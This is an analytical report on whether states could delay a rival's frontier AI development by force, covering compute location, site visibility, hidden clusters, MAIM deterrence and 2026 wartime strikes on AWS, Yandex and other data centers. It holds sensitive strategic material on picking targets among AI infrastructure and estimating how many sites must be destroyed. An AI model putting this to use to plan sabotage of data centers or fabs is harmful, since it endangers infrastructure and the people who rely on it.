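# The feasibility of disabling a rival's frontier AI effort by force

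## What does a frontier AI effort consist of, and what would disabling it mean?

A frontier AI effort consists of everything a state or company uses to develop the most capable AI systems: chips, data centers, electricity, staff, software and the trained models themselves. American companies run the largest such efforts, with Chinese companies behind them. As the military value of these systems became plain, strategists began to ask whether a state could stop or delay a rival's effort by attacking its data centers, its power supply or the factories that make its chips. The best-known answer is "Superintelligence Strategy", a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It argues that AI projects are easier to sabotage than to defend. Whether that is right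 depends on which parts of an effort an attack can destroy and how long the defender needs to replace them.

### The parts of the effort

AI chips are processors that specialize in the matrix multiplication on which neural networks run. Nvidia is the main seller, while Google, Amazon and, in China, Huawei design their own. Because these chips differ widely in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates this figure by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the number for an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is a rough measure of computing power, or compute, because it does not account for how fast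 chips exchange data with one another, which matters a good deal in training.

The chips are housed in data centers. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of these sites from satellite images and permits, defines an AI data center as one or more buildings, usually within ten kilometers of each other, with a common owner or operator and specialized AI hardware. The largest need as much electricity as a city. The chips turn nearly all of it into heat, so the sites need cooling systems that can remove that much heat. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent to the power that the computing hardware requires.

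*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes the supply chain behind the installed chips. Engineers design the chip with specialized software, one factory makes it on silicon wafers while others produce its memory, and other plants package it, test it and build it into servers. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a small number of chip factories, or fabs, produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and a handful of suppliers provide the fast memory and the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A new fab typically takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

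The remaining parts have hardly any physical presence. Training a model produces a file of weights, the numerical settings that encode what the model has learned. A developer can keep copies of the weights, code and training data in as many places as it likes. Algorithms, the methods by which a developer gets more out of each chip, are recorded in that code and in published papers, and the staff know them. A missile that hits a data center can wreck chips, buildings, transformers and cooling equipment, but it doesn't affect a copy of the weights on another continent or researchers who work elsewhere. An attack on infrastructure therefore removes the means of making further progress but leaves most of the progress already made.

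### Three uses of compute

Developers use compute to train new models, run experiments and serve customers, and an attack would affect each use differently. A final training run, which produces the model a company releases, occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. According to *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), developers link these chips closely in one cluster because the chips must constantly exchange results at very high speed. Experiments come in all sizes. Serving customers, or inference, consists of many small, independent jobs, so a company that loses one site can send them to another.

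The final training run takes a fairly small share of a frontier developer's R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that such runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. For two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the estimates were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Three companies make a small sample, and the figures measure spending rather than calculations. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, so the final run's share of the actual calculation is probably higher. Even so, the pattern is a problem for an attacker. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. By the same logic, a developer that lost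 its chips but kept its notes could also reproduce its own results for a fraction of what it first spent.

Customers use a large part of what remains. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent about $4.1 billion on training models in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference, according to press reports that Epoch AI used for its breakdown. Compute can move quickly between these uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic says that it treats its compute as "a single, fungible pool" shared between its own work and that of its customers. With the 2025 split, Anthropic could in principle have lost two-fifths of its compute and kept its research at full strength by cutting off every customer. The lost revenue would have been ruinous, though a government that had taken over the effort might accept it. There are also practical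 limits, as Anthropic warns in the same filing that leased or dedicated infrastructure may suit it poorly if its needs change.

### The scale in 2026

In late November 2026 the largest known AI data center was Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimated its compute at about 1.48 million H100-equivalents and the power capacity of its computing hardware alone at 1,246 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. An Amazon site that serves Anthropic was second in power, with 1,037 megawatts and 818,000 H100-equivalents. An Oracle site that serves OpenAI had less power, at 824 megawatts, but more compute, at 1.02 million H100-equivalents, because its chips do more work per watt, so a site's power capacity is a poor guide to how much compute a strike would destroy.

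Few single industrial sites have ever cost as much as these. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) gives a capital cost of $39.3 billion for the Amazon site and $31.2 billion for the Oracle site. These are all outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true values.

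Epoch AI tracked 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and overheads. New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. The list is far from complete. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, the sites on it at the end of March 2026 held 5.2 million H100-equivalents, while manufacturers had sold 20.2 million through 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced American developers together probably used less than half.

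An attacker who destroyed the largest data center campuses would still leave a great deal of compute intact, some of it held by cloud companies and other firms in the same country. Military planners use the word "reconstitution" for regaining a lost capability by repairing it, replacing it or reallocating what survives. For AI, reallocation may well be the quickest of the three.

### Stock and flow

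A state's stock of compute is what it has installed, and its flow is what it adds each month. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, draws this distinction for arms control. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a sale of chips affects a country's capacity briefly, whereas a chip industry can supply it for many years. Similarly, an attack on data centers removes chips that would soon have become obsolete, while an attack on fabs removes years of future chips but leaves installed chips running.

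Halting the flow of new chips can set a state back much further than destroying the chips it already has. Suppose a state has 100 units of compute, its stock doubles every year, and an attack destroys half of it while new chips keep arriving on schedule. The state is back at 100 units after about seven months. It reaches 150 units five months later than it otherwise would have, and 350 units only about two months late, because the lost 50 units become a smaller share of the growing total. Even if the attack destroyed the entire stock, the state would be back at 100 units after a year. If the attacker instead halts the flow and leaves the stock alone, the state still has 100 units after two years, when it would otherwise have had 400.

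The example makes the defender's position look better than it is in one respect, because new chips are useless until buildings and power are ready for them. It also assumes steady growth, and recent growth in the largest individual sites more than supports that assumption. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, if a strike destroyed today's largest site, the largest site a year later would be about three times its size.

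Hardware accounts for only half of the growth in effective compute, a measure that also counts gains from better algorithms, which let the same chips achieve more. Even if an attacker could freeze a rival's number of chips, the rival's progress would slow but not stop, because its staff would keep improving its algorithms.

### Delay and denial

Disabling an AI effort can mean several things, some much harder than others. The least ambitious aim is to interrupt one training run, perhaps because the attacker believes the model being trained will be dangerous. Developers save the state of a run at intervals, so if a saved copy survives elsewhere, they lose only the work done since the last save and the time needed to find another cluster.

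To delay a rival by months, an attacker would have to destroy a large part of the stock, including compute that the rival could otherwise reallocate. A delay of years requires damaging the flow as well, which for most countries means attacking fabs and suppliers abroad. Denial means preventing the rival's success rather than postponing it, and it lasts only as long as the attacker strikes again whenever the rival rebuilds. It also requires good damage assessment, or estimates of what each strike destroyed, because the rival could continue with a single large cluster that the attacker missed.

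How much delay would be enough is a political judgment. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, counts an attack as significant if it sets American development back by at least six months. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) hope to hold off destabilizing projects "for some years", until states can agree on a system of verification. Neither standard requires permanent denial, so the case for threatening force could still hold if force can only delay a project, but it would fail if the delay lasted only a few weeks.

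### The claim that attack is easier than defense

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry that one state might build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field, and either use it to dominate the others or lose control of it. They argue that rivals would threaten to sabotage the project before that happened. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the major powers because AI projects are so easy to sabotage.

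"Superintelligence Strategy" lists the means in rising order of severity. States would begin with espionage, to learn what a rival is building. Covert sabotage by insiders or hackers would follow, then open cyberattacks, then physical ("kinetic") attacks on data centers. The last step is broader hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. The paper considers kinetic attacks probably unnecessary. Delaney's list goes further, to assassinations of researchers, then conventional missile strikes, then the use of nuclear weapons, and he thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

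Hendrycks and Khoja, answering critics in September 2025, give the fullest case for why attack should have the advantage. They say that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that a state cannot easily put them underground. They add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A developer in a race could hardly spare the time and effort to fix all of these weaknesses.

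These reasons support different kinds of attack. Lax security helps spies and hackers but does little for a bomber, and a fragile supply chain is as vulnerable to a blockade as to a missile. The original paper describes a deterrent that would work mostly without physical force, so someone could accept that AI projects are easy to sabotage and still doubt that bombing them would achieve much. All the reasons concern how easy it is to do damage, and only the one about supply chains indicates how long the damage would last. Critics have focused on this gap, arguing that a determined defender would soon replace what it had lost.

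In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) judge that the potential for sabotage is probably high as long as frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change. They list as open questions how effective the various methods of sabotage are and how long a state would need to produce its own chips or build a data center.

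## Where is American and Chinese AI compute, and can a rival find it?

Published estimates place 72 to 75 percent of the world's AI compute in the United States and 10 to 15 percent in China. Neither government publishes a count of its AI chips, so analysts infer these shares from trade records, sales and lists of known sites, all of which are incomplete. An attacker would also need to know how many sites hold the compute, which regions and countries they are in, and whether it had missed any.

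### National shares

The latest estimate of where AI compute is located comes from customs records. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so most chips pass through customs at least once before they reach a data center. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, customs records imply that 72 percent of the compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips that China makes itself. The records depend on accurate declarations, and they miss any undeclared shipment of a server after it first arrives.

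Analysts can also start from sales. Epoch AI uses earnings reports, industry analysts and the press to estimate how many chips each manufacturer has delivered, then assigns the chips to owners based on what sellers and buyers disclose, according to its *FAQ* on chip ownership. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* derives a Chinese share of about 11 percent from this data, measured in power. Measuring by power probably overstates China's share of computing capacity, because Chinese-made chips do less work per watt. The ownership data covers the largest American cloud companies, the AI developer xAI and Chinese customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), so it doesn't show who owns the remaining chips.

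The third method is to list known clusters of GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that Nvidia and others sell for AI. In May 2025 Epoch AI used such a list to estimate that about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. The list relies mainly on company announcements and press reports, so it misses clusters that companies choose not to announce. Together, the estimates suggest that the United States has five to seven times as much compute as China.

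Forecasters disagree about whether China will catch up. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share of AI compute will rise to about 15 percent by 2031. But Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. On those figures, China's share could grow only if its companies kept getting foreign chips or Huawei regained access to foreign memory.

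### How many sites hold it

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But each company spreads its chips over many sites, so an attacker would still have many buildings to hit.

The best public count of sites is Epoch AI's list of AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that in early December 2026 the list covered 46 percent of the AI compute in operation worldwide, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 79 percent. In late November the list had 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power in total. The five largest, all American, had 4.4 gigawatts, or 28 percent, and the other 94 averaged 120 megawatts. Colossus 2, the largest, had about 8 percent of the list's power and so perhaps 4 percent of the world's compute.

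If power can stand in for compute, these figures suggest that half of American compute is at roughly 18 to 70 sites. That half is about 36 percent of the world total. The list covers 46 percent, so an attacker would have to destroy almost four-fifths of the capacity on it, even if every listed site were American. The five largest sites account for 28 percent of the world total. None of the others has more than 636 megawatts, so the attacker would also have to destroy at least 13 of them, or about 65 if they were all of average size. Some of the listed sites are abroad, which pushes the number up.

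Uncertainty about the list's coverage matters more than the arithmetic. If the list covers only 30 percent of the world's compute, all 99 sites together hold less than half of America's. If it covers 79 percent, between 10 and 28 sites would hold half. A planner with only public data couldn't tell which case is true.

Finding most of the compute, say nine-tenths, would mean locating much smaller sites as well. Epoch AI warns that there are enough data centers under 100 megawatts to add up to a significant amount. Between September and early December 2026 its list grew from 86 sites to about 99, but the share of world AI compute it covered rose only from 44 to 46 percent, partly because the world total was growing too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page also links to a separate database of more than 500 GPU clusters. There are probably hundreds of smaller sites.

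The largest sites hold a small but slowly growing share of AI compute. The record for compute at a single site doubles every seven months, while the computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If both trends continue, the top few sites will hold a larger share each year. Several of the largest each serve a single developer, so an attack could hurt one company far more than the country as a whole.

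Nobody has published a comparable count for China. The closest available evidence is Epoch AI's estimate that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2, or roughly 80,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, depending on which of Epoch AI's recent figures for Colossus 2 one uses. China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If no Chinese site were larger than this one, it would take at least ten sites to hold half of that compute. The real number is probably several times higher because most sites must be smaller.

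### Regions, and compute abroad

Developers build American AI data centers where they can get electricity and fiber-optic connections. Of the 99 sites on Epoch AI's list, 15 are in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. Epoch AI says many of the newer ones cluster near major power infrastructure in the Midwest and the South. Companies once put data centers close to large cities to give users quick answers, and they still do for some kinds of inference. Training doesn't require quick responses to users, so developers can build for it wherever they find land and power.

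Since 2022, China's national program "Eastern Data, Western Computing" has steered new data centers toward western and inland provinces, where land and energy are cheaper than on the crowded coast. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), an analysis for an Estonian defense think tank, reports that the program aimed to raise national computing capacity to 300 exaflops in 2025, or 300 billion billion calculations a second at 32-bit precision. That target covers more than AI chips, so it can't be converted into H100-equivalents. In 2023, China had 633 large and hyperscale data centers, 14 national supercomputing centers and 60 "intelligent computing" centers, the Chinese term for data centers designed for AI. These counts suggest that Chinese compute is scattered over many modest sites, but they don't show how many chips each site holds.

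Companies from both countries also use compute elsewhere. Five American companies alone own 71 percent of the world's compute. American firms together probably own more than the 72 percent that customs records place in the United States, so some of their chips must be abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains why the share abroad may grow. In some parts of the United States a grid connection takes years, and some counties have stopped approving new data centers. Gulf states offer cheap energy, permissive rules and large sums from their sovereign wealth funds. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centers there.

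Conflicting American and Chinese rules give Chinese companies a different reason to rent the best chips abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that American regulators require Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 chip to use it only inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations. Nvidia now calls itself "effectively foreclosed" from China's data center market.

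Such capacity has grown quickly in Southeast Asia. In one November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's list, a site in southern Malaysia had 473 megawatts of IT power and ranked fifth in the world. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can use many clusters remotely through cloud services, so a cluster's location does not establish who benefits from it. To destroy compute that a rival rents abroad, an attacker would have to strike a third country and would probably cut off customers from several others.

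### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI's list of frontier data centers covered 13 American sites when it launched in November 2025, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A year later, its researchers had used commercial satellite images, public documents and the news to find enough sites to account for nearly half of the world's AI compute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis uses satellite images for a similar database, which it sells to companies. Intelligence agencies can add better satellites, intercepted communications and human sources, so a rival government is likely to know at least as much as the public record shows.

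Large AI data centers are hard to hide. Even the fastest take a year or more to build, and the cleared land shows up in free satellite images. An observer who checks these images regularly can see the roofs going on and the equipment arriving, and so can learn of a new site many months before it opens.

Analysts can also estimate how much power the computing hardware can use from the type and size of the cooling equipment, which is visible because it usually extends outside the buildings. Where Epoch AI could check these estimates against other evidence, such as a known number of chips, they fell between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. The method can fail badly when analysts misjudge what they are looking at. At one site, Epoch AI's researchers mistook the type of cooling and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, before they corrected the error.

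Public records about power supply can help locate data centers and estimate their size. In the United States, data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and many local governments put these documents online. Permits often list the number and capacity of the generators, which analysts can use to estimate the site's capacity. Some applications also name the owner and the number of buildings planned. Grid operators also announce large new loads. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that governments look for undeclared sites by examining existing power grids and off-grid generation. The paper puts the demand of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts, which is hard to hide in a regional grid.

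Purchases provide some information that images can't. Epoch AI usually doesn't know which chips a building contains, so it assumes they are the model the owner was mainly buying about three months before the site opened. This inference is reasonable if the company buys one kind of chip but weaker if it buys several, and it would fail if chips were secretly moved between sites.

An attacker who knew a site's location and power capacity would still lack much of the information they would want. Epoch AI's researchers often cannot tell which developer uses a data center or how much of it, because cloud companies tend to keep their contracts secret. Power capacity is also a poor guide to activity, since these sites draw only 60 to 80 percent of it on average. Satellite images and permits don't show whether the chips are training a new model, running experiments or serving customers.

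Public evidence can show where the big clusters are, but only someone with access to the developer, such as a spy, a hacker or a talkative employee, can identify which one is hosting a particular training run. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to stop one dangerous project with a few strikes, as some supporters of MAIM do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human intelligence as highly feasible, and an AI company's secrecy is probably much easier to penetrate than a military program's. Without such a source, an attacker would have to hit every cluster large enough to host the run.

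### The thinner record on China

Much of this evidence is unusually good in the United States because companies there announce their plans and local governments publish permits. Elsewhere the documents vary widely, and some data centers have no public permits. Epoch AI includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States to balance its list, but most of the list is still American. Federal Reserve staff (2026) compared national computing capacity and treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they covered only verified systems and much of China's infrastructure is opaque. They left China out of their figures for planned clusters through 2030 because they had too little information.

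The difference affects warning time as well as the count. Observers can read about an American site before construction begins, but may learn of a Chinese one only when a satellite captures the building work. Chinese intelligence therefore has the easier search, even though the United States has several times as much compute to find.

Smuggling makes the Chinese total even more uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of all the compute in the country. It based this on two estimates. One measures how many chips were diverted from the legitimate supply chain, using allegations made in 2024 and 2025 and adjusting for false or exaggerated claims and for smuggling that was never alleged. The other measures resale inside China from the number of sellers and the volumes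 they handle. The two should roughly agree, because smuggled chips are first diverted and then resold, and they do overlap substantially.

Trade statistics offer a partial check on the smuggling estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap of more than $3 billion consistent with smuggling through Malaysia, but the gap isn't proof, because trading partners' figures often differ for innocent reasons. The smuggling estimate leaves out compute that Chinese customers rent from cloud companies abroad, which adds to the total available to Chinese developers but not to the number of chips inside China.

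Smuggling hides a chip's owner better than its location. A smuggled chip may well be in an ordinary commercial data center, with cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph. An attacker may find the building but seriously underestimate what is inside, because it assumes the site holds only the chips that its owner bought legally. That would also distort the attacker's damage assessment, which would start from the wrong total.

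### How much could stay hidden

*How to Catch a GPU*, a 2026 study of how states might enforce an agreement to limit AI, gives the most direct published estimate of hidden capacity. It considers facilities of 100 to 100,000 H100-equivalents and concludes that outsiders cannot entirely rule out a hidden site of any size in that range if the owner is determined to conceal it, though hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult. It is hard to judge from public information how small a site intelligence agencies could find by combining all their methods.

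The study uses chip production to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Analysts can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents produced to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which the study gives as a rough upper limit. A cluster anywhere near that size is very unlikely, because nearly all the untraced chips would have to end up in the same place.

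The limit is less useful in a conflict than under a treaty because it counts chips whose owners are unknown, while an attacker needs to know where a rival's chips are. A government that wanted a secret cluster could take chips from companies whose purchases are publicly recorded and move them to an unidentified site. More than half of the world's AI compute is outside the sites on Epoch AI's list. Most of it is surely in ordinary commercial data centers that nobody is trying to hide, but it amounts to far more than a million chips.

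Power limits what a state could do with that pool. A site with 10,000 H100 chips would draw about 13 megawatts and could pass for one of the roughly 500 data centers above 10 megawatts that researchers counted worldwide in 2023. A site with 100,000 would draw about 130 megawatts, which would be conspicuous on the public grid, though newer chips need less power. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, the same compute would need only about 85 megawatts of IT power. The operator could also generate power off the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a state with naval reactors might be able to do this covertly. Building underground would help hide the data center, and the paper warns that outsiders may be unable to tell it from other underground construction.

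A hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have about one-fifteenth of Colossus 2's compute. If the compute of the largest known site has doubled every seven months, that site was the same size in August 2024. With today's algorithms, the same chips could train a considerably better model than they could then. The hidden site would fall further behind the largest known sites every year, but if an attack destroyed those, it might be its owner's largest remaining cluster.

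## What has happened when data centers were attacked in war?

In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine all struck data centers in wartime. The strikes interrupted services for days to many months and permanently destroyed some customers' data. Operators have disclosed much less about damage to chips, and none of the sites held a frontier training cluster, so the strikes are only indirect evidence about AI development. They do show how fire, smoke and water affect such buildings, and how badly outsiders can misjudge the damage.

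### Iranian strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran retaliated against Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases. Its targets included data centers run by AWS, Amazon's cloud division. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, an authority on data center reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider (one of the largest operators). Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because AWS hosts American military work there.

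AWS sells computing by region. Each region contains several "availability zones", which are separate data centers or groups of them with their own power, cooling and network connections, so a region should keep working if it loses one. The UAE region had three zones. According to AWS's (2026) customer event log, objects struck a data center in one of them on the afternoon of March 1, local time, and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power to the building and its generators while they put the fire out. The other two zones kept running, and AWS expected to recover within hours.

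About 17 hours later, a second zone lost power. AWS's main storage service had kept working after the first outage, but now many requests to it failed, and customers couldn't start new machines anywhere in the region. AWS then confirmed that drones had hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had damaged one in Bahrain by striking nearby. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some cases water from fire suppression caused more damage. Several large UAE banks, two payment firms and the ride-hailing service Careem reported disruptions.

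AWS's estimate of the repair time grew from hours on March 1 to "at least a day" on March 2 and "several months" on April 30. On September 15, AWS announced that some of the losses were permanent. In the UAE, it could not restore resources and data that existed only in the zone that failed first, but it was still working on the other two zones. In Bahrain, a second zone had failed in April and taken the whole region offline, and AWS could not restore anything that existed only there. AWS promised further news on the UAE in the coming months and on Bahrain in early 2027, so the Bahrain region will probably be offline for at least eight months.

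From the first days of March, AWS had urged customers to move, and most of those in Bahrain did so before the second zone failed. But so many customers crowded into the surviving UAE zones in the first hours that some had to wait for machines or accept a different type. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, points out that banks, hospitals and government agencies often have to keep their data inside the country by law, so they could not switch to a region abroad and had to wait for service to return.

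By March 3, AWS had adapted its storage service so that customers could save and retrieve new files without waiting for repairs. Many older files remained unavailable until AWS could restore the damaged sites. A company with enough engineers can bring back part of a service in days even if the building stays offline for months.

The long outage is a poor guide to how quickly a determined state could rebuild. Amazon could serve most of its customers from other regions, and it had little reason to send scarce servers to sites that might soon be hit again. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* reports that the Revolutionary Guards later claimed another attack on an AWS building in Bahrain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* notes that in October Iran's security chief threatened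 data centers again if the fighting resumed. A conflict over AI would give the defender a much stronger motive to rebuild, but also the attacker a much stronger motive to strike again.

The strikes also affected plans for new capacity. The UAE is revising its plans for a major AI data center project and may disperse it or put parts of it underground, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Tom's Hardware reports in *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* that OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to take a fifth of a planned five-gigawatt complex in the UAE but had still not signed a lease more than a year later. The project may have had other problems, but if an attacker wants to slow a rival's growth, scaring investors could matter as much as the physical damage.

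### A Ukrainian host with capacity abroad

Russian forces struck Ukrainian data centers in the early autumn of 2026. On September 23 they destroyed the Kyiv data center of MiroHost, a web-hosting company. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Scientific American* that the staff were in a shelter elsewhere at the time.

MiroHost lost the entire site, but the strike affected only about one customer in twenty. The company had reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia to replace its Ukrainian equipment if an attack destroyed it. Olshansky says this meant roughly doubling its capacity. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security firm Infoblox, told Stokel-Walker that cloud providers already let customers spread their work across regions, but many don't because it costs more and is technically complicated.

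Web hosting suits this approach because, like inference, it consists of many small jobs that can run anywhere. A developer that wanted equal protection for its largest training cluster would need a second cluster of similar size. The developer could use chips that were serving customers, but only if enough of them were at the same site.

### Ukrainian strikes on Yandex and Sberbank

Ukraine described its October strikes as a response to the Russian ones. Its main target was Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine and offers taxis, payments and cloud computing. Drones hit a Yandex site in the Ryazan region on the night of October 7 to 8, one in the Kaluga region the following night, and one in the Vladimir region on the night of October 10 to 11. According to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026), these were three of the company's six data centers. The Ryazan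 and Vladimir sites stopped completely, and the Kaluga site lost several modules.

All three sites were small by the standards of frontier AI. Татар-информ's *«Яндекс» не может восстановить почти 3% данных клиентов Cloud после атак БПЛА* puts their power capacity at about 12 megawatts in Ryazan, 63 in Kaluga and 40 in Vladimir. Their combined capacity is less than a tenth of Colossus 2's. The Kaluga site, the largest, was the only one that kept running in part. This may suggest that larger sites are harder to knock out entirely, but one case can't establish it.

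The outage nevertheless reached far beyond the company. Yandex's mail, payment, storage and taxi services failed or worked only partly, and so did the websites of news outlets, shops and an airport that rented its cloud. Some users said they couldn't buy food because their money was in Yandex accounts. People in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis. UA.News' *Three Data Centers in One Week* (2026) counts more than 80 affected cloud services, including the interface that other companies use to access Yandex's language model, YandexGPT.

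Yandex, like Amazon, had prepared for the loss of one site at a time. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* cites a person familiar with Yandex's systems, who told the news site The Bell that the company could manage without one data center, would have serious trouble without two, and might lose its core services without three. Operators plan mainly for accidents, which seldom disable several separate sites in the same week, whereas an attacker can do so deliberately.

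Yandex recovered much faster than Amazon did in the Gulf. By October 11 it had restored search, maps, email and taxis, with some functions missing. Its cloud platform was still in emergency mode on October 12, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Its advertising service, a major source of income, resumed in the week of October 19, according to 72news.ru's *Яндекс объявил финансовые результаты за III квартал 2026 года* (2026). On October 29 Yandex announced that users could reach every service again, but that engineers were still restoring some features.

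In November Yandex Cloud said it had restored access to 97.16 percent of customer data but could not recover the other 2.84 percent, because of "critical damage to equipment" and because the affected customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. AI developers can also protect their model weights and research code with backups.

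Industry forecasts about Yandex's hardware were more pessimistic than the company's own statements. The Insider cites the newspaper Kommersant, whose industry source expected replacement equipment to take up to six months to arrive. Other market participants thought it almost impossible to buy a large number of servers before the end of the year. CNews' *«Яндекс» потерял в прибыли из-за увлечений ИИ и музыкой* (2026) reports that Yandex withdrew its financial forecast for 2026 but said it would not raise its capital spending, because it had already invested in reserve capacity and bought the necessary equipment. If that is true, Yandex recovered quickly because it had spare capacity, as MiroHost did, though Yandex's was in its own country.

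Ukraine then hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. The Council on Foreign Relations dates the strike to the week of October 12. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026) says Ukraine struck about five data centers of Yandex, Sberbank and the internet company VK during October. An unfinished site usually holds few or no chips, so attacking one reduces the flow of new compute but not the existing stock. It may be the easier target for an attacker who only wants delay, since the builders have less to protect it with and rerouting work can't replace capacity that was due next year.

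### Conflicting accounts of the supercomputers

The Yandex case matters for AI mainly because the sites held three supercomputers, two at Ryazan and one at Vladimir, that the company used mostly to train neural networks. They run on Nvidia A100 chips, predecessors of the H100. The Council on Foreign Relations says Russia cannot easily replace these A100s. TechRadar gives the machines' peak speeds as 29, 20 and 21 petaflops, or about 70 million billion calculations per second in total. That corresponds to a few thousand A100s, far too few for a final training run at the frontier.

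Within a week of the first Ukrainian strike on Yandex's data centers, four specialists told the science outlet T-invariant they were convinced that the company's computing capacity had suffered badly (republished in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development*, 2026). Even if the flames had not reached the machines, they said, soot could have entered with the cooling air. Soot conducts electricity, so it can short-circuit a densely packed board, and combustion products corrode the board's connections. The specialists expected that cleaning would take months and that replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years. The article warned that Russia could fall behind Kazakhstan in AI as early as November.

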